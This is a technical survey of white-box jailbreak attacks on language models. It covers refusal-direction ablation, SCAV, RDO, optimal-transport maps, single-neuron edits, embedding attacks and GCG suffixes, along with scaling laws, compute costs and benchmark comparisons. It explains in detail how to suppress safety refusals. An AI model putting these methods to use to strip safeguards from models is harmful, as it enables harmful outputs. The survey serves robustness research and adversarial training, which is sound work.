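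Ablation moves the harmful activation less than SCAV does, but the classifier still gives the ablated activation a 0.67% chance of being malicious, which is above the threshold. SCAV is the only one of the three methods that leaves the harmless request's activation unchanged.

In real models, w and the difference in means generally point in different directions. The difference in means depends only on the centers of the two groups, while the best boundary also depends on how each group is spread out. Xu, Huang and colleagues criticize two earlier attacks for deriving a direction from differences between randomly paired malicious and safe requests, because such a direction can miss the boundary or point the wrong way.

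Their own direction also depends on how the classifier penalizes large weights. When they replaced the standard L2 penalty with the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, the success rate measured by phrase matching dropped from 100% to 0%.

SCAV only changes layers where the classifier's accuracy on new requests is above 90%. In Vicuna and Llama 2, this mostly excludes the early layers, since accuracy passes 95% around the tenth or eleventh layer. SCAV works through the remaining layers from earliest to latest, calculating each shift from the activation produced by the earlier shifts. Changing one layer is often not enough. After a shift at a single layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the classifiers at later layers again gave the request a rising probability of being malicious. Changing several layers in a row prevented this.

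SCAV protects the quality of replies by keeping each shift as short as possible. GPT-4 found flaws in 2% to 10% of SCAV's replies, compared with 62% to 66% of the embedding attack's replies on the same test. Human raters found flaws in 8% to 12% of SCAV's replies. Replacing the calculated shifts with one hand-picked distance for a range of layers raised the rate of flaws by up to 20 percentage points. However, each shift is guaranteed to be the shortest only for the classifier, and a shorter one might be enough to stop the model from refusing.

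### A refusal direction trained by gradient descent

The difference in means describes how activations differ between two groups of requests. Its effect on the model's behavior enters only afterwards, when Arditi and colleagues choose among the candidates. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead train the direction for the effect they want. Their method, Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO), starts from a random vector r and improves it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss has three parts:

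L = λ₁ L_ablation + λ₂ L_addition + λ₃ L_retain

- L_ablation is low if the model gives a compliant answer to a harmful request while r is ablated.
- L_addition is low if the model refuses a harmless request while r is added at one layer.
- L_retain is low if ablating r hardly changes the model's output on harmless requests. It is the KL divergence between the outputs with and without ablation, over about 30 tokens.

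The λ values set the weight of each part. After each gradient step, RDO rescales r to length one.

The example texts for all three parts of RDO come from the model under attack. To get compliant answers, Wollschläger and colleagues ablate the difference-in-means direction and record the first 30 tokens of the model's answers to harmful requests. They add the same direction to get refusals and generate the ordinary answers without any intervention. RDO as tested therefore builds on the older difference-in-means method, although they note that any effective attack could supply the compliant answers.

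The target here is a 30-token answer that the model itself produced, while GCG targets a short opening written by someone else. Using the model's own answer avoids pushing it towards wording it would rarely use.

RDO's main advantage over the difference in means is that it has fewer side effects. Ablating either direction gave similar success rates on JailbreakBench, while with subtraction RDO did better on average. Averaged over seven models, ablating the RDO direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than ablating the difference in means. The benefit varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 without intervention, 63.3 with the difference in means ablated and 67.9 with RDO, but for the 3B model of the same family the scores were 57.2, 54.2 and 54.5.

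The retain loss also gives the attacker more choice. In many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for them to be useful. RDO can train a direction at a layer the attacker chooses while limiting side effects, and raising λ₃ reduces side effects further but also lowers attack success somewhat. Wollschläger and colleagues also used RDO to find several different refusal directions in the same model.

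### Matching whole distributions

Two groups of activations can differ in their spread as well as in their means. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, use a map that takes both into account. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible, measured here by the average squared distance. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best map has a simple form:

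T(x) = A x + b

The matrix A adjusts the spread, and b shifts the mean. In one dimension, with harmful activations of mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and harmless ones of mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, this becomes

T(x) = μ₂ + (σ₂ / σ₁)(x − μ₁)

If the two groups have the same spread, the transport map is a shift by the difference in means. In the earlier example, the components of the two means along r̂ were 3.6 for harmful requests and −1.4 for harmless ones. Suppose the spreads differ, with standard deviations of 2 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. A harmful request with a component of 7.6 lies two standard deviations above its group's mean. Subtracting r leaves it at 2.6, four standard deviations above the harmless mean. The transport map takes it to 0.6, which is two standard deviations above the harmless mean and so within the normal range.

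Calculating a full map would require reliable estimates of how thousands of activation values vary together, and 128 examples per group are far too few for that. Nanfack and colleagues therefore use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the recorded activations vary most, and they calculate the map only for those. They use validation requests to select one or two layers at which to apply it, usually around the middle of the network.

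Both restrictions are needed to preserve the quality of the text. When one layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat was changed, a map in one or two directions succeeded 81% to 82% of the time, as judged by a safety classifier. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.0 to at most about 8.6. With ten directions, perplexity rose to 45.1 and the success rate fell to 76.1% by the classifier's judgment, but it was 100% by phrase matching, which can't detect garbled text. Changing very late layers also made the model repeat itself.

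With two layers changed, the method's success rate was 4 to 37 percentage points higher than directional ablation's on all six models tested. The largest gap, on Llama-2-13B-Chat, may be exaggerated because ablation scored only 46.5% there. Arditi and colleagues got 61.0% with the equivalent weight edit in their own test without a system prompt, although the two papers used different judges.

The higher success rate came with worse predictions on ordinary text. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing two layers raised perplexity on such text from 9.2 to 15.9, while ablation left it almost unchanged. One likely reason is that the map has no condition like SCAV's threshold, so it moves the activations of all text that passes through the layer, including those that were already harmless.

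### Changing a single neuron

All the methods so far change vectors with thousands of entries, but Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, change only one number. Each MLP computes many intermediate values, called neurons, and combines them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. The attack fixes one of these values at a constant m for every token of the prompt and the reply.

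The models tested have between hundreds of thousands and over two million such neurons, so the attack needs a way to find a suitable one. As in GCG, a gradient supplies a shortlist and exact tests decide. Kazemi and colleagues define a loss that rises as refusal becomes less likely, and they score each neuron by

score = G · (a_harmless − a_harmful)

G is the gradient of this loss with respect to the neuron's activation, averaged separately over harmful and harmless requests and then summed. The two a values are the neuron's average activations on each kind of request. The score therefore estimates how much less likely a refusal would be if the neuron's activation on harmful requests matched its activation on harmless ones.

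This estimate is only approximate, like GCG's estimate for a token swap. Kazemi and colleagues therefore take the five neurons with the highest scores, try a range of constants for each on validation requests, and keep the neuron and constant that succeed most often. The neuron they kept was not always the one with the highest score.

On JailbreakBench, this attack succeeded on an average of 91.7% of requests across seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply was coherent and did not refuse. Directional ablation reached 93.1% under the same judge. Fixing a single entry of the residual stream worked much less well, with success rates of at best 45% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39% on Qwen3-8B.

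Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear function that an MLP applies to each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to carry their own meaning. The residual stream has no such step, so a meaningful direction in it is usually spread over many entries.

A constant can do considerable damage, because it replaces the neuron's normal value even where the neuron would have been silent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models lost 8.8 points on average, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 18.2. Kazemi and colleagues therefore developed a second version that adapts to the request. It first runs the model on the prompt without any change and reads the neuron's peak value v at the template tokens after the request. It then sets the neuron to

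k · m · (v / d) − d, but never beyond m

where d is the usual gap between the neuron's values on harmful and harmless requests, and k is 1 or 2. If the request activates the neuron as strongly as a typical harmful one, v is close to d and the neuron goes to m. On a harmless request v is close to zero, which leaves only the small value −d.

This version reduced the average loss on MMLU to 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 for directional ablation, and still succeeded on 90.4% of the harmful requests. Like SCAV, it decides where to intervene by using the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

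## How many numbers does each attack control?

The single-neuron attack fixes one value inside the model, while an embedding attack with twenty added vectors sets tens of thousands of values. Both can stop a refusal, so an attack that controls more numbers isn't necessarily stronger.

Tokens and vectors can be compared by counting bits. A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so one token from Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits. A vector in the same model has 4,096 entries, which at 16 bits each carry 65,536 bits. The model also has about 350,000 MLP neurons.

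| Attack | What the attacker sets | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of 20 tokens | 20 choices from 32,000 tokens | about 299 |
| 20 free input vectors | 81,920 numbers | about 1.3 million |
| One direction | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 |
| One neuron | Which neuron, and one value for it | about 34 |

Even 299 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes, far too many to try. But these bit counts are upper limits. If many suffixes work on a request, specifying one of them takes fewer than 299 bits, and some differences between 16-bit numbers may have no effect on the model.

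Mu and colleagues found that nearly every token in a GCG suffix contributes. They found the same for two variants, removing only 1.5% of the tokens from 20-token I-GCG suffixes and 4.5% from AmpleGCG suffixes of the same length. However, a position can matter even if many different tokens would work equally well there.

### A scaling law for forced text

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) relates how many numbers an attacker controls to how much text the attacker can force a model to produce. This scaling law first appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023).

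The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can fool the model. An attacker can adjust all 150,528 numbers in a typical picture, while the classifier chooses among only about 1,000 classes. Fort hypothesizes that this mismatch makes the attacks possible. Experimenters can test this on a language model because it is also a classifier, with each possible continuation of t tokens as a class. A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵗ continuations, so they can make the output space as large as they need by lengthening the target.

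If the attacker controls the vectors of *a* input tokens, and t_max is the length of the longest target they can force, the law is

t_max = κ · a

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of output tokens that one controlled vector can determine.

The multiplier depends on the size of the vectors, so Fort also defines an attack resistance χ, the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit. With *d* entries per vector and *p* bits per entry, the attacker controls a · d · p bits. The target contains t_max · log₂ V bits. Dividing the first by the second gives

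χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

In an attack on tokens, an input token and an output token carry the same number of bits, so the resistance is simply 1/κ_token. Suppose now that a bit of input has the same effect whether it comes from a token or from a vector. The two resistances are then equal, and it follows that

κ_token / κ = log₂ V / (d · p)

For Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 entries per vector and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, this ratio is about 0.0019, so one token should control about 1/500 as much text as one free vector. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, the predicted fraction is about 1/4,400.

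### What Fort measured

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The context and the target were both random tokens, so that knowledge of language would not help. Fort used gradient descent to adjust a perturbation added to the vectors of the first *a* tokens, directly after the embedding layer. Fort calls these activation attacks, but in this report's terms they are embedding attacks. Fort tried attacking later layers only in exploratory runs.

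Fort scored each run by the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly, and defined t_max as the target length at which this share fell to 50%. To simulate an attacker who controls less than one vector, Fort also used a single perturbation for up to eight context-target pairs at once.

On Pythia-1.4B, the number of tokens controlled grew almost linearly with the number of vectors attacked. One vector controlled 124 tokens, two controlled 262, four controlled 511 and eight controlled 910. When one vector was used for eight pairs at once, it controlled about 17 tokens in each. On Pythia-70M, placing up to about 100 tokens between the attacked vectors and the target did not weaken the attack. Beyond that distance, its strength declined slowly.

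| Model | Entries per vector (d) | Multiplier (κ) | Resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

In the abstract, Fort describes χ as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. The Pythia models fit that range, but the other three models lie above it. Phi-1's χ is about three times that of Pythia-1.4B, although their vectors are the same size. The evidence that κ grows with *d* is also mixed, because Pythia-2.8B has a larger *d* than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ.

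For the comparison with token attacks, Fort used only Pythia-70M and targets of one, two and four tokens. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at each attacked position in turn and kept the one that made the target most likely. Forcing one token took 11.7 attack tokens, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. Fort's combined estimate of κ_token is 0.12, or about eight attack tokens per output token.

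| Attack on Pythia-70M | Output tokens per attacked token (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Tokens | 0.12 | 8.3 |

A free vector therefore controls about 200 times as much text as a token does, but tokens control 2.6 times as much text per bit. Fort considers this unsurprising because models are trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

### How good is the prediction?

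The measured ratio of the two multipliers is about 0.005, which is 2.6 times the predicted 0.0019. The resistances differ by the same factor.

The 2.6 is uncertain. Fort's combined estimate appears to give the most weight to the least precise of the three token results. Weighting the results by the inverse square of their errors, as is usual, gives a κ_token of about 0.1 and a discrepancy of a little over 2.

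Agreement within a factor of 2 or 3 is good for a theory this simple, but the test is not strict. Under the same type of attack, χ varies by a factor of 3.3 between models. The prediction also depends on *p*, which Fort sets to 16 because the models store activations as 16-bit numbers. Fort thinks models very likely use fewer bits. If the effective number were about 6, the two resistances for Pythia-70M would match exactly, so adjusting *p* can remove much of the discrepancy.

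The token search is also weaker than GCG in that it never revisits a position it has already filled. A search that revises earlier choices might force the same targets with fewer tokens, which would lower the token resistance below 8.3 and widen the gap between the two attacks.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used GCG to search for the shortest prompt that makes a Pythia model produce an exact string. They removed a token after each success and added five after each failure. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string. This agrees with Fort in that a prompt token controls at most about one random output token, but it doesn't show whether GCG would need two prompt tokens or eight for each output token.

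### Tests on other models

The linear form of the law has theoretical support. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that the length up to which an attacker can force every possible text grows at most in proportion to the number of free input vectors. The proof compares two counts. Let the vectors lie within a radius *r*, and let ε be the smallest difference between inputs that the model registers. Then *m* vectors of *d* entries allow at most

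(1 + 2r/ε)^(d · m)

distinguishable inputs. Under greedy decoding each input leads to one output, while there are Vⁿ possible texts of *n* tokens. Once Vⁿ is the larger number, some texts are out of reach, and the reachable share shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Solving for *n* gives a maximum of

m · d · log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂ V

This is Fort's law with a resistance of 1 and log₂(1 + 2r/ε) bits per entry. It sets a ceiling, and real attacks stay well below it. Meyer and colleagues trained one to five vectors to make models from four families reproduce texts exactly. For one Qwen model, they report an almost perfectly linear relationship between the number of vectors and the length of text. Across seven models, the calculated ceiling for passages from books was 8 to 20 times the measured value, or 5 to 11 times after they allowed for models' uneven use of their vector space.

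Results from *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) can be used to check whether χ is constant. The paper describes training a single input vector to make a model reproduce sequences of random words. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both use vectors with 2,048 entries, but adding the trained vector increased the number of correctly predicted tokens by 295 for Llama and 144 for Pythia. Fort's formula converts these gains into resistances (χ) of about 6.5 and 14.5.

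The Pythia value is close to Fort's 16.3, while the Llama value is less than half of that. The Llama value is also below the 8.3 that Fort found for tokens on Pythia-70M, so the greater efficiency of tokens may not hold for newer models. The comparison is rough because some words consist of several tokens, and the later tokens in a word are easier to predict, which inflates the count.

Kuratov and colleagues also show that the limit is on how much of the model's uncertainty about a text the vector can remove, rather than on the text's length. With one trained vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words, yet the amount of uncertainty removed differed by only about 7%. Book passages can be longer because the model predicts much of their wording without help, so the attacker has to supply only the rest.

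### Why one direction or one neuron can be enough

Getting a model to stop refusing takes far less control than forcing it to output a random text, because the model already knows how to comply. Memorized text can also take less control. For almost half of a set of famous quotes, Schwarzschild and colleagues found a prompt with fewer tokens than the quote that made Pythia-1.4B output it. The prompt only has to select a quote the model has stored, not specify each word.

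A jailbreak might need only a short suffix. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening once in a million times. Making this opening likely takes about 20 bits of control, since 2²⁰ is about a million. At Fort's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, that would require 166 input bits, or about 11 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A 20-token suffix would be more than long enough, even though at the same rate it could force the model to output only two or three random tokens. This rate comes from a 70-million-parameter model without refusal training, so the numbers are only illustrative.

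The single-neuron attack needs even fewer bits than this calculation suggests. Kazemi and colleagues chose among at most a few million neurons and tried 47 constants for each of the five best candidates. Specifying one of two million neurons takes 21 bits, and specifying one of 47 constants takes fewer than 6. The whole attack can therefore be specified in 27 bits, less information than two tokens carry, yet it succeeded on more than 90% of requests on average.

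This does not contradict the proof by Meyer and colleagues, which limits how many different texts an attacker can force. A small change can still strongly affect one behavior if a component of the model controls that behavior. Qwen3-14B has at least three neurons that can each control it alone.

Which number the attacker changes can matter more than how many they change. Fixing the value of one entry in the residual stream works much less well than fixing the value of one neuron, though each is a single number. Kazemi and colleagues found that the values of the best residual-stream entries overlapped heavily between harmful and harmless requests, while the values of the refusal neurons clearly separated the two.

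The count of 4,096 numbers in a refusal direction is misleading for a different reason. Instead of searching over all of them, Arditi and colleagues choose among ready-made candidates, one for each layer and template position. With 32 layers and five template positions, there would be 160 candidates, and picking one takes about 7 bits. Almost all the information in the direction comes from the model and the example requests.

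The count also leaves out how often an attack applies its numbers. Directional ablation applies the same vector twice in every layer at every token position. In a model with 32 layers, this changes 6,400 activations for a text of 100 tokens. An embedding attack with twenty vectors stores twenty times as many numbers but directly changes only twenty activations, and any further effects depend on how the model processes those activations.

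Controlling more numbers doesn't reliably make a jailbreak stronger. Schwinn and colleagues' universal attack on Vicuna weakened as they added vectors. Gu and colleagues ended many refusals with random noise, choosing only its layer and scale.

How many numbers an attack controls is therefore a reasonable guide to how much arbitrary text it can force, but a poor guide to whether it can end a refusal. Most of the extra capacity to force text is of little use for a jailbreak, because the attacker would already need to have a harmful answer to force it word for word.

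## What does each attack cost to run?

An attacker uses compute once to find an attack and again each time they run it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, separates the two because the split between them varies by attack. GCG uses most of its compute to search for a suffix. Best-of-N jailbreaking does little searching but samples many replies.

The simplest unit for comparing searches is the pass. A forward pass runs the model on a text and computes the loss, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for comparing attacks in FLOPs instead of running time. The GPU, software and batch size can change the running time by orders of magnitude without making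 the attack any harder.

### An illustration

Suppose GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, which is its default according to *Claudini*. Testing the candidates takes 256,000 forward passes, and computing the gradients takes another 500 forward and 500 backward passes. An embedding attack of 500 steps has no candidates to test, so it needs only the 500 forward and 500 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, GCG uses the equivalent of 257,500 forward passes and the embedding attack uses 1,500, so GCG takes about 170 times as much compute.

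This is only an illustration, and both of its assumptions are open to question. In training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. An attacker doesn't change the weights, so can skip their gradients. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts such a backward pass as one forward pass, which would raise the ratio to 257. The two attacks also rarely need the same number of steps.

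A formula covers both points. With B candidates per step and a backward pass that costs as much as c forward passes,

cost ratio = (B + 1 + c) / (1 + c) · (GCG steps / embedding steps)

The first factor compares the compute needed for a single step and depends mainly on the number of candidates. For c = 1, it is 65 instead of 257 with the 128 candidates that Xiao and colleagues used. The gradients account for only 0.6% of GCG's compute in the illustration, so a faster version has to test fewer candidates, use less compute to test each one, or take fewer steps.

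### Measured costs

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of passes for eleven universal attacks on versions of one Llama model with eight billion parameters. GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes. An embedding attack and an attack on a later layer each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. GCG therefore took about 4 to 21 times as many passes in total, or 3 to 14 times as many if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

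This gap is much smaller than in the illustration because GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, while the embedding attack ran for 600. Che and colleagues chose these budgets, which are not the numbers of steps at which the two attacks became equally successful. The pass counts are also only a rough measure of compute, because the texts differed in length. A pass also seems to cover a whole batch of example requests, since 5,120 is exactly ten times 512.

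BEAST, a text attack that builds a suffix by beam search without gradients, took 630 forward passes, fewer than the embedding attack. Fine-tuning took even less compute, at 1 to 16 forward and backward passes.

Adversarial training offers another comparison, because developers must attack a model many times while training it to refuse anyway. R2D2, the version that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, uses GCG for these attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced GCG with an embedding attack, which makes small changes to the prompt's vectors. They report that models trained this way also became more robust to GCG.

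R2D2 needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to attack one training example, while the embedding attack needed 10 of each. Counting all passes equally, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needed 128.5 times as many. It needed 257 times as many per step, but its attack ran for 5 steps and the embedding attack ran for 10.

Running times are roughly consistent with this. On one A100 GPU, a weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 6.1 seconds per example, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the embedding attack, a ratio of 122.

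Xhonneux and colleagues report that, over the whole of training, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many model passes as CAPO, one of their two training methods. Their pass count for the other method, CAT, would give a ratio of about 700. Both ratios depend on how long each method trained and on its batch size, so the ratio per example is more useful for comparing the attacks themselves.

| Comparison | Suffix attack, forward / backward | Embedding attack, forward / backward | Ratio if c = 1 | Ratio if c = 2 |
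|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 256,500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 257 | 172 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, per training example | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 129 | 86 |
| Che and colleagues, per universal attack | 5,120–25,600 / 10–50 | 600 / 600 | 4–21 | 3–14 |

He and colleagues made a more complete FLOP estimate for language models that classify text, for example as spam. On a model with eight billion parameters, each training example took 3,750 trillion FLOPs with R2D2, 185 trillion with CAT and 167 trillion with latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks a later layer. R2D2 used 20 to 22 times as much compute as the other two on this model, but only 4 to 6 times as much on two smaller models.

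These ratios are lower partly because they include the compute for updating the model, which every method needs. The version of R2D2 that He and colleagues used also prepares a pool of attacked examples in advance, so the compute for preparing them is spread over the whole training run.

They also show that attacking a later layer can take less compute than attacking the embeddings. The backward pass can stop at the layer under attack, so an attack halfway through the network needs only about half a backward pass. In their timings on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, a training step took 0.65 seconds with LAT and 0.79 seconds with CAT.

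Schwinn and colleagues report the largest gap. Their embedding attacks on single requests produced an affirmative reply after 9 steps on average, and they describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. Nine steps take as much compute as 27 forward passes if c = 2, and the GCG run in the illustration takes about 9,500 times that. But this ratio compares the embedding attack's average number of steps to a first success with GCG's full budget of 500 steps. GCG often succeeds before then, so the gap between first successes would be smaller.

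### What makes a suffix search expensive

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned models never to write the word "purple" and then used GCG to make them write it. Each suffix had to work on ten training prompts, and finding one took an average of 12 hours on an A100 GPU. The fine-tuning that it defeated had taken less than one hour on the same kind of GPU.

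Most of these suffixes targeted models that had been trained against exactly this output, so twelve hours is not typical for a jailbreak. For one model, GCG found a 20-token suffix in 100 steps before this fine-tuning. Afterwards it needed 100 tokens and 500 steps, and once Kim and colleagues had also trained the model on GCG suffixes, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Longer suffixes also increase the compute needed for each pass. Because the compute for a suffix search depends heavily on how well the model resists it, a single GPU-hour figure is a poor guide to GCG in general.

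### Directions computed from activations

Attacks that calculate their change from recorded activations use compute differently. Arditi and colleagues run the model once on each of 256 requests to compute the difference in means. Choosing among the 160 candidates in the earlier example takes about 15,400 passes, because each candidate needs 32 passes for each of three tests: ablation, addition and side effects. Skipping the last fifth of the layers in the search reduces this to about 12,000.

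By this estimate, finding a refusal direction takes about as many forward passes as the GCG runs of Che and colleagues, and more than an embedding attack on one request, but this is only about a sixteenth of the illustrative GCG run. It needs no backward passes, and each test uses only the probabilities for the first token of a reply. Most importantly, the attacker does this work once per model and can then use the same direction for all requests.

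SCAV avoids most of this selection because it calculates each shift with a formula. Xu, Huang and colleagues usually trained on 280 instructions, but five pairs of malicious and safe instructions were enough for a success rate close to 100%, measured by phrase matching. This measure does not show whether the answers were useful.

The single-neuron attack needs gradients to shortlist candidates, then tests 235 combinations of neuron and constant on validation requests. Adding random noise at a middle layer requires no calculation in advance, but the attacker still has to find a layer where it works.

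The attacks also differ in the data they require.

| Attack | Example requests | Example answers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | The request itself | One target opening |
| GCG, universal suffix | 25 harmful | A target opening for each |
| Universal embedding attack | 130 harmful | A target opening for each |
| Difference in means | 160 harmful and 160 harmless | None |
| SCAV | 140 malicious and 140 safe | None |
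| Fine-tuning by Che and colleagues | 16 to 64 harmful | A compliant answer for each |

These are the numbers that researchers used, and smaller ones could also work. Schwinn and colleagues note that an embedding attack can work with a single harmful instruction. In their comparison, the universal version reached a success rate of 88.8% after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, while fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach 88.8%. The embedding attack also used less memory than fine-tuning and no examples of harmful answers.

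### What pass counts leave out

Pass counts leave out the difficulty of getting access to the model. An activation attack has to run on the target itself, while a suffix search can run on a smaller model if the suffix it finds also works on the target. Since the compute for a pass is proportional to the number of parameters, searching on a model one-tenth the size of the target would reduce the illustrative ratio from 170 to 17.

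The count also doesn't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel. With enough hardware, GCG can test all 512 candidates in a step at once, but in both attacks the steps must run one after another. With unlimited hardware, 500 steps of GCG would take perhaps twice as long as 500 steps of an embedding attack, rather than 170 times as long.

Applying an attack takes little extra compute in almost every case. A suffix or a set of trained input vectors lengthens the prompt by about twenty positions. Directional ablation intervenes at every token, but for a model with seven billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, this adds only about one million operations per token to the roughly 14 billion the model already performs. The special software may slow the model down more than the extra arithmetic does.

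The equivalent weight edit removes even this overhead, because the edited model runs at its normal speed. The edit takes about four operations for each weight it changes, while a forward pass takes about two operations per weight and token, so the whole edit takes no more compute than processing two tokens. The adaptive single-neuron attack is an exception to the low overhead during use, because it needs one pass over each prompt before it can set its neuron.

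Generating the replies also takes compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 330 trillion FLOPs and a 256-token reply takes 3.8 trillion. One step therefore uses as much compute as 87 replies, and an attacker could often do better by sampling more replies and searching less. If the GCG step tested 512 candidates, an embedding attack's step on the same text would take about 2 trillion FLOPs, or half as much as a reply. A successful nine-step embedding attack would then use no more compute than about five replies, so checking whether it worked would be a large part of the total.

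An attacker has to search for a universal attack only once and can then use it on many requests. Under the assumptions of the illustration, fitting one suffix to 25 requests takes up to 6.4 million candidate evaluations, because GCG has to test each candidate on every request. In practice it takes fewer, since GCG adds the requests one at a time. Even at 6.4 million evaluations, a universal suffix takes less computation than separate suffixes once the attacker has more than 25 requests, and over 1,000 requests it averages 6,400 evaluations per request. For an attacker with many requests, how often a suffix or a direction works may matter more than the difference in the computation needed to find it.

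### Faster suffix searches

Mu and colleagues list several earlier attempts to reduce the computation GCG needs. Probe-Sampling uses a smaller draft model to process candidate suffixes faster, and Faster-GCG combines a penalty on the distance between tokens with greedy sampling. Their own method, Mask-GCG, cut search time by about 17%.

Xiao and colleagues report a larger gain. Their method, BOSS, made the search 2.0 to 2.4 times faster for GCG and two of its variants. I-GCG's search time fell from 410 to 172 minutes, and that of GJO, which drops some constraints on the reply, fell from 340 to 166. BOSS also raised GCG's success rate, so GCG's search time per successful test request on the source model fell by a factor of more than four, from 5.4 to 1.2 minutes.

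The source of the time saving is unclear. The staged search runs ten searches of 30 steps and four continuations of 50, for a total of 500 steps, the same as plain GCG. With the same number of candidates and requests per step, the number of passes should be about the same. Xiao and colleagues credit the stages for the saving, but stages alone do not reduce the computation in each pass. Better use of the GPU could explain the difference. In their appendix, they also describe the standard deviations in one results table as placeholders, so these numbers need confirmation.

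*Claudini* compares methods at equal compute, so its improvements over GCG are in the quality of the suffixes. An attacker could probably also match GCG's result with less compute, but the comparison does not measure how much less.

A speedup of 2.4 times would reduce the illustrative ratio from 170 to about 70, and the improvement per successful request would reduce it to about 40. Activation attacks are also coming to need less compute. He and colleagues calculated their perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, then applied them to the full model, which cut the compute for a training step by about 20%. With these gains, a suffix search still takes tens of times as much compute as an embedding attack run for the same number of steps.

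## What have direct comparisons on refusal benchmarks shown?

Activation attacks usually score higher than GCG on refusal benchmarks, often by a wide margin. It is hard to tell how much of that margin comes from attacking activations, because none of the comparisons below runs both attacks under the same conditions.

Four studies print scores for both. Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with GCG, and Xu, Huang and colleagues did the same for SCAV. Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty (2025), in *SABER*, take the activation from an earlier layer, rescale it and add it to a later layer. Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, leave the activations alone and change the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. They run the model under a neutral system prompt, one that lifts all restrictions and one that demands strict refusal. They then combine the three sets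 of scores:

z = z_neutral + α · (z_unrestricted − z_strict)

This output steering acts after the last layer, so it isn't strictly an activation attack, but like one, it requires the attacker to control how the model runs.

The table gives success rates in percent. Numbers in parentheses come from runs without the model's default system prompt. For SCAV and soft prompts, the two numbers are the percentages of 50 AdvBench and 50 StrongREJECT requests that got useful answers.

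| Attack | Model | Requests | Score | GCG | Origin of the GCG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Llama-2 7B | HarmBench | 22.6 (79.9) | 34.5 | Earlier published results |
| Weight edit | Llama-2 13B | HarmBench | 6.9 (61.0) | 28.0 | Earlier published results |
| Weight edit | Llama-2 70B | HarmBench | 4.4 (62.9) | 36.0 | Earlier published results |
| Weight edit | Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 79.2 (74.8) | 79.5 | Earlier published results |
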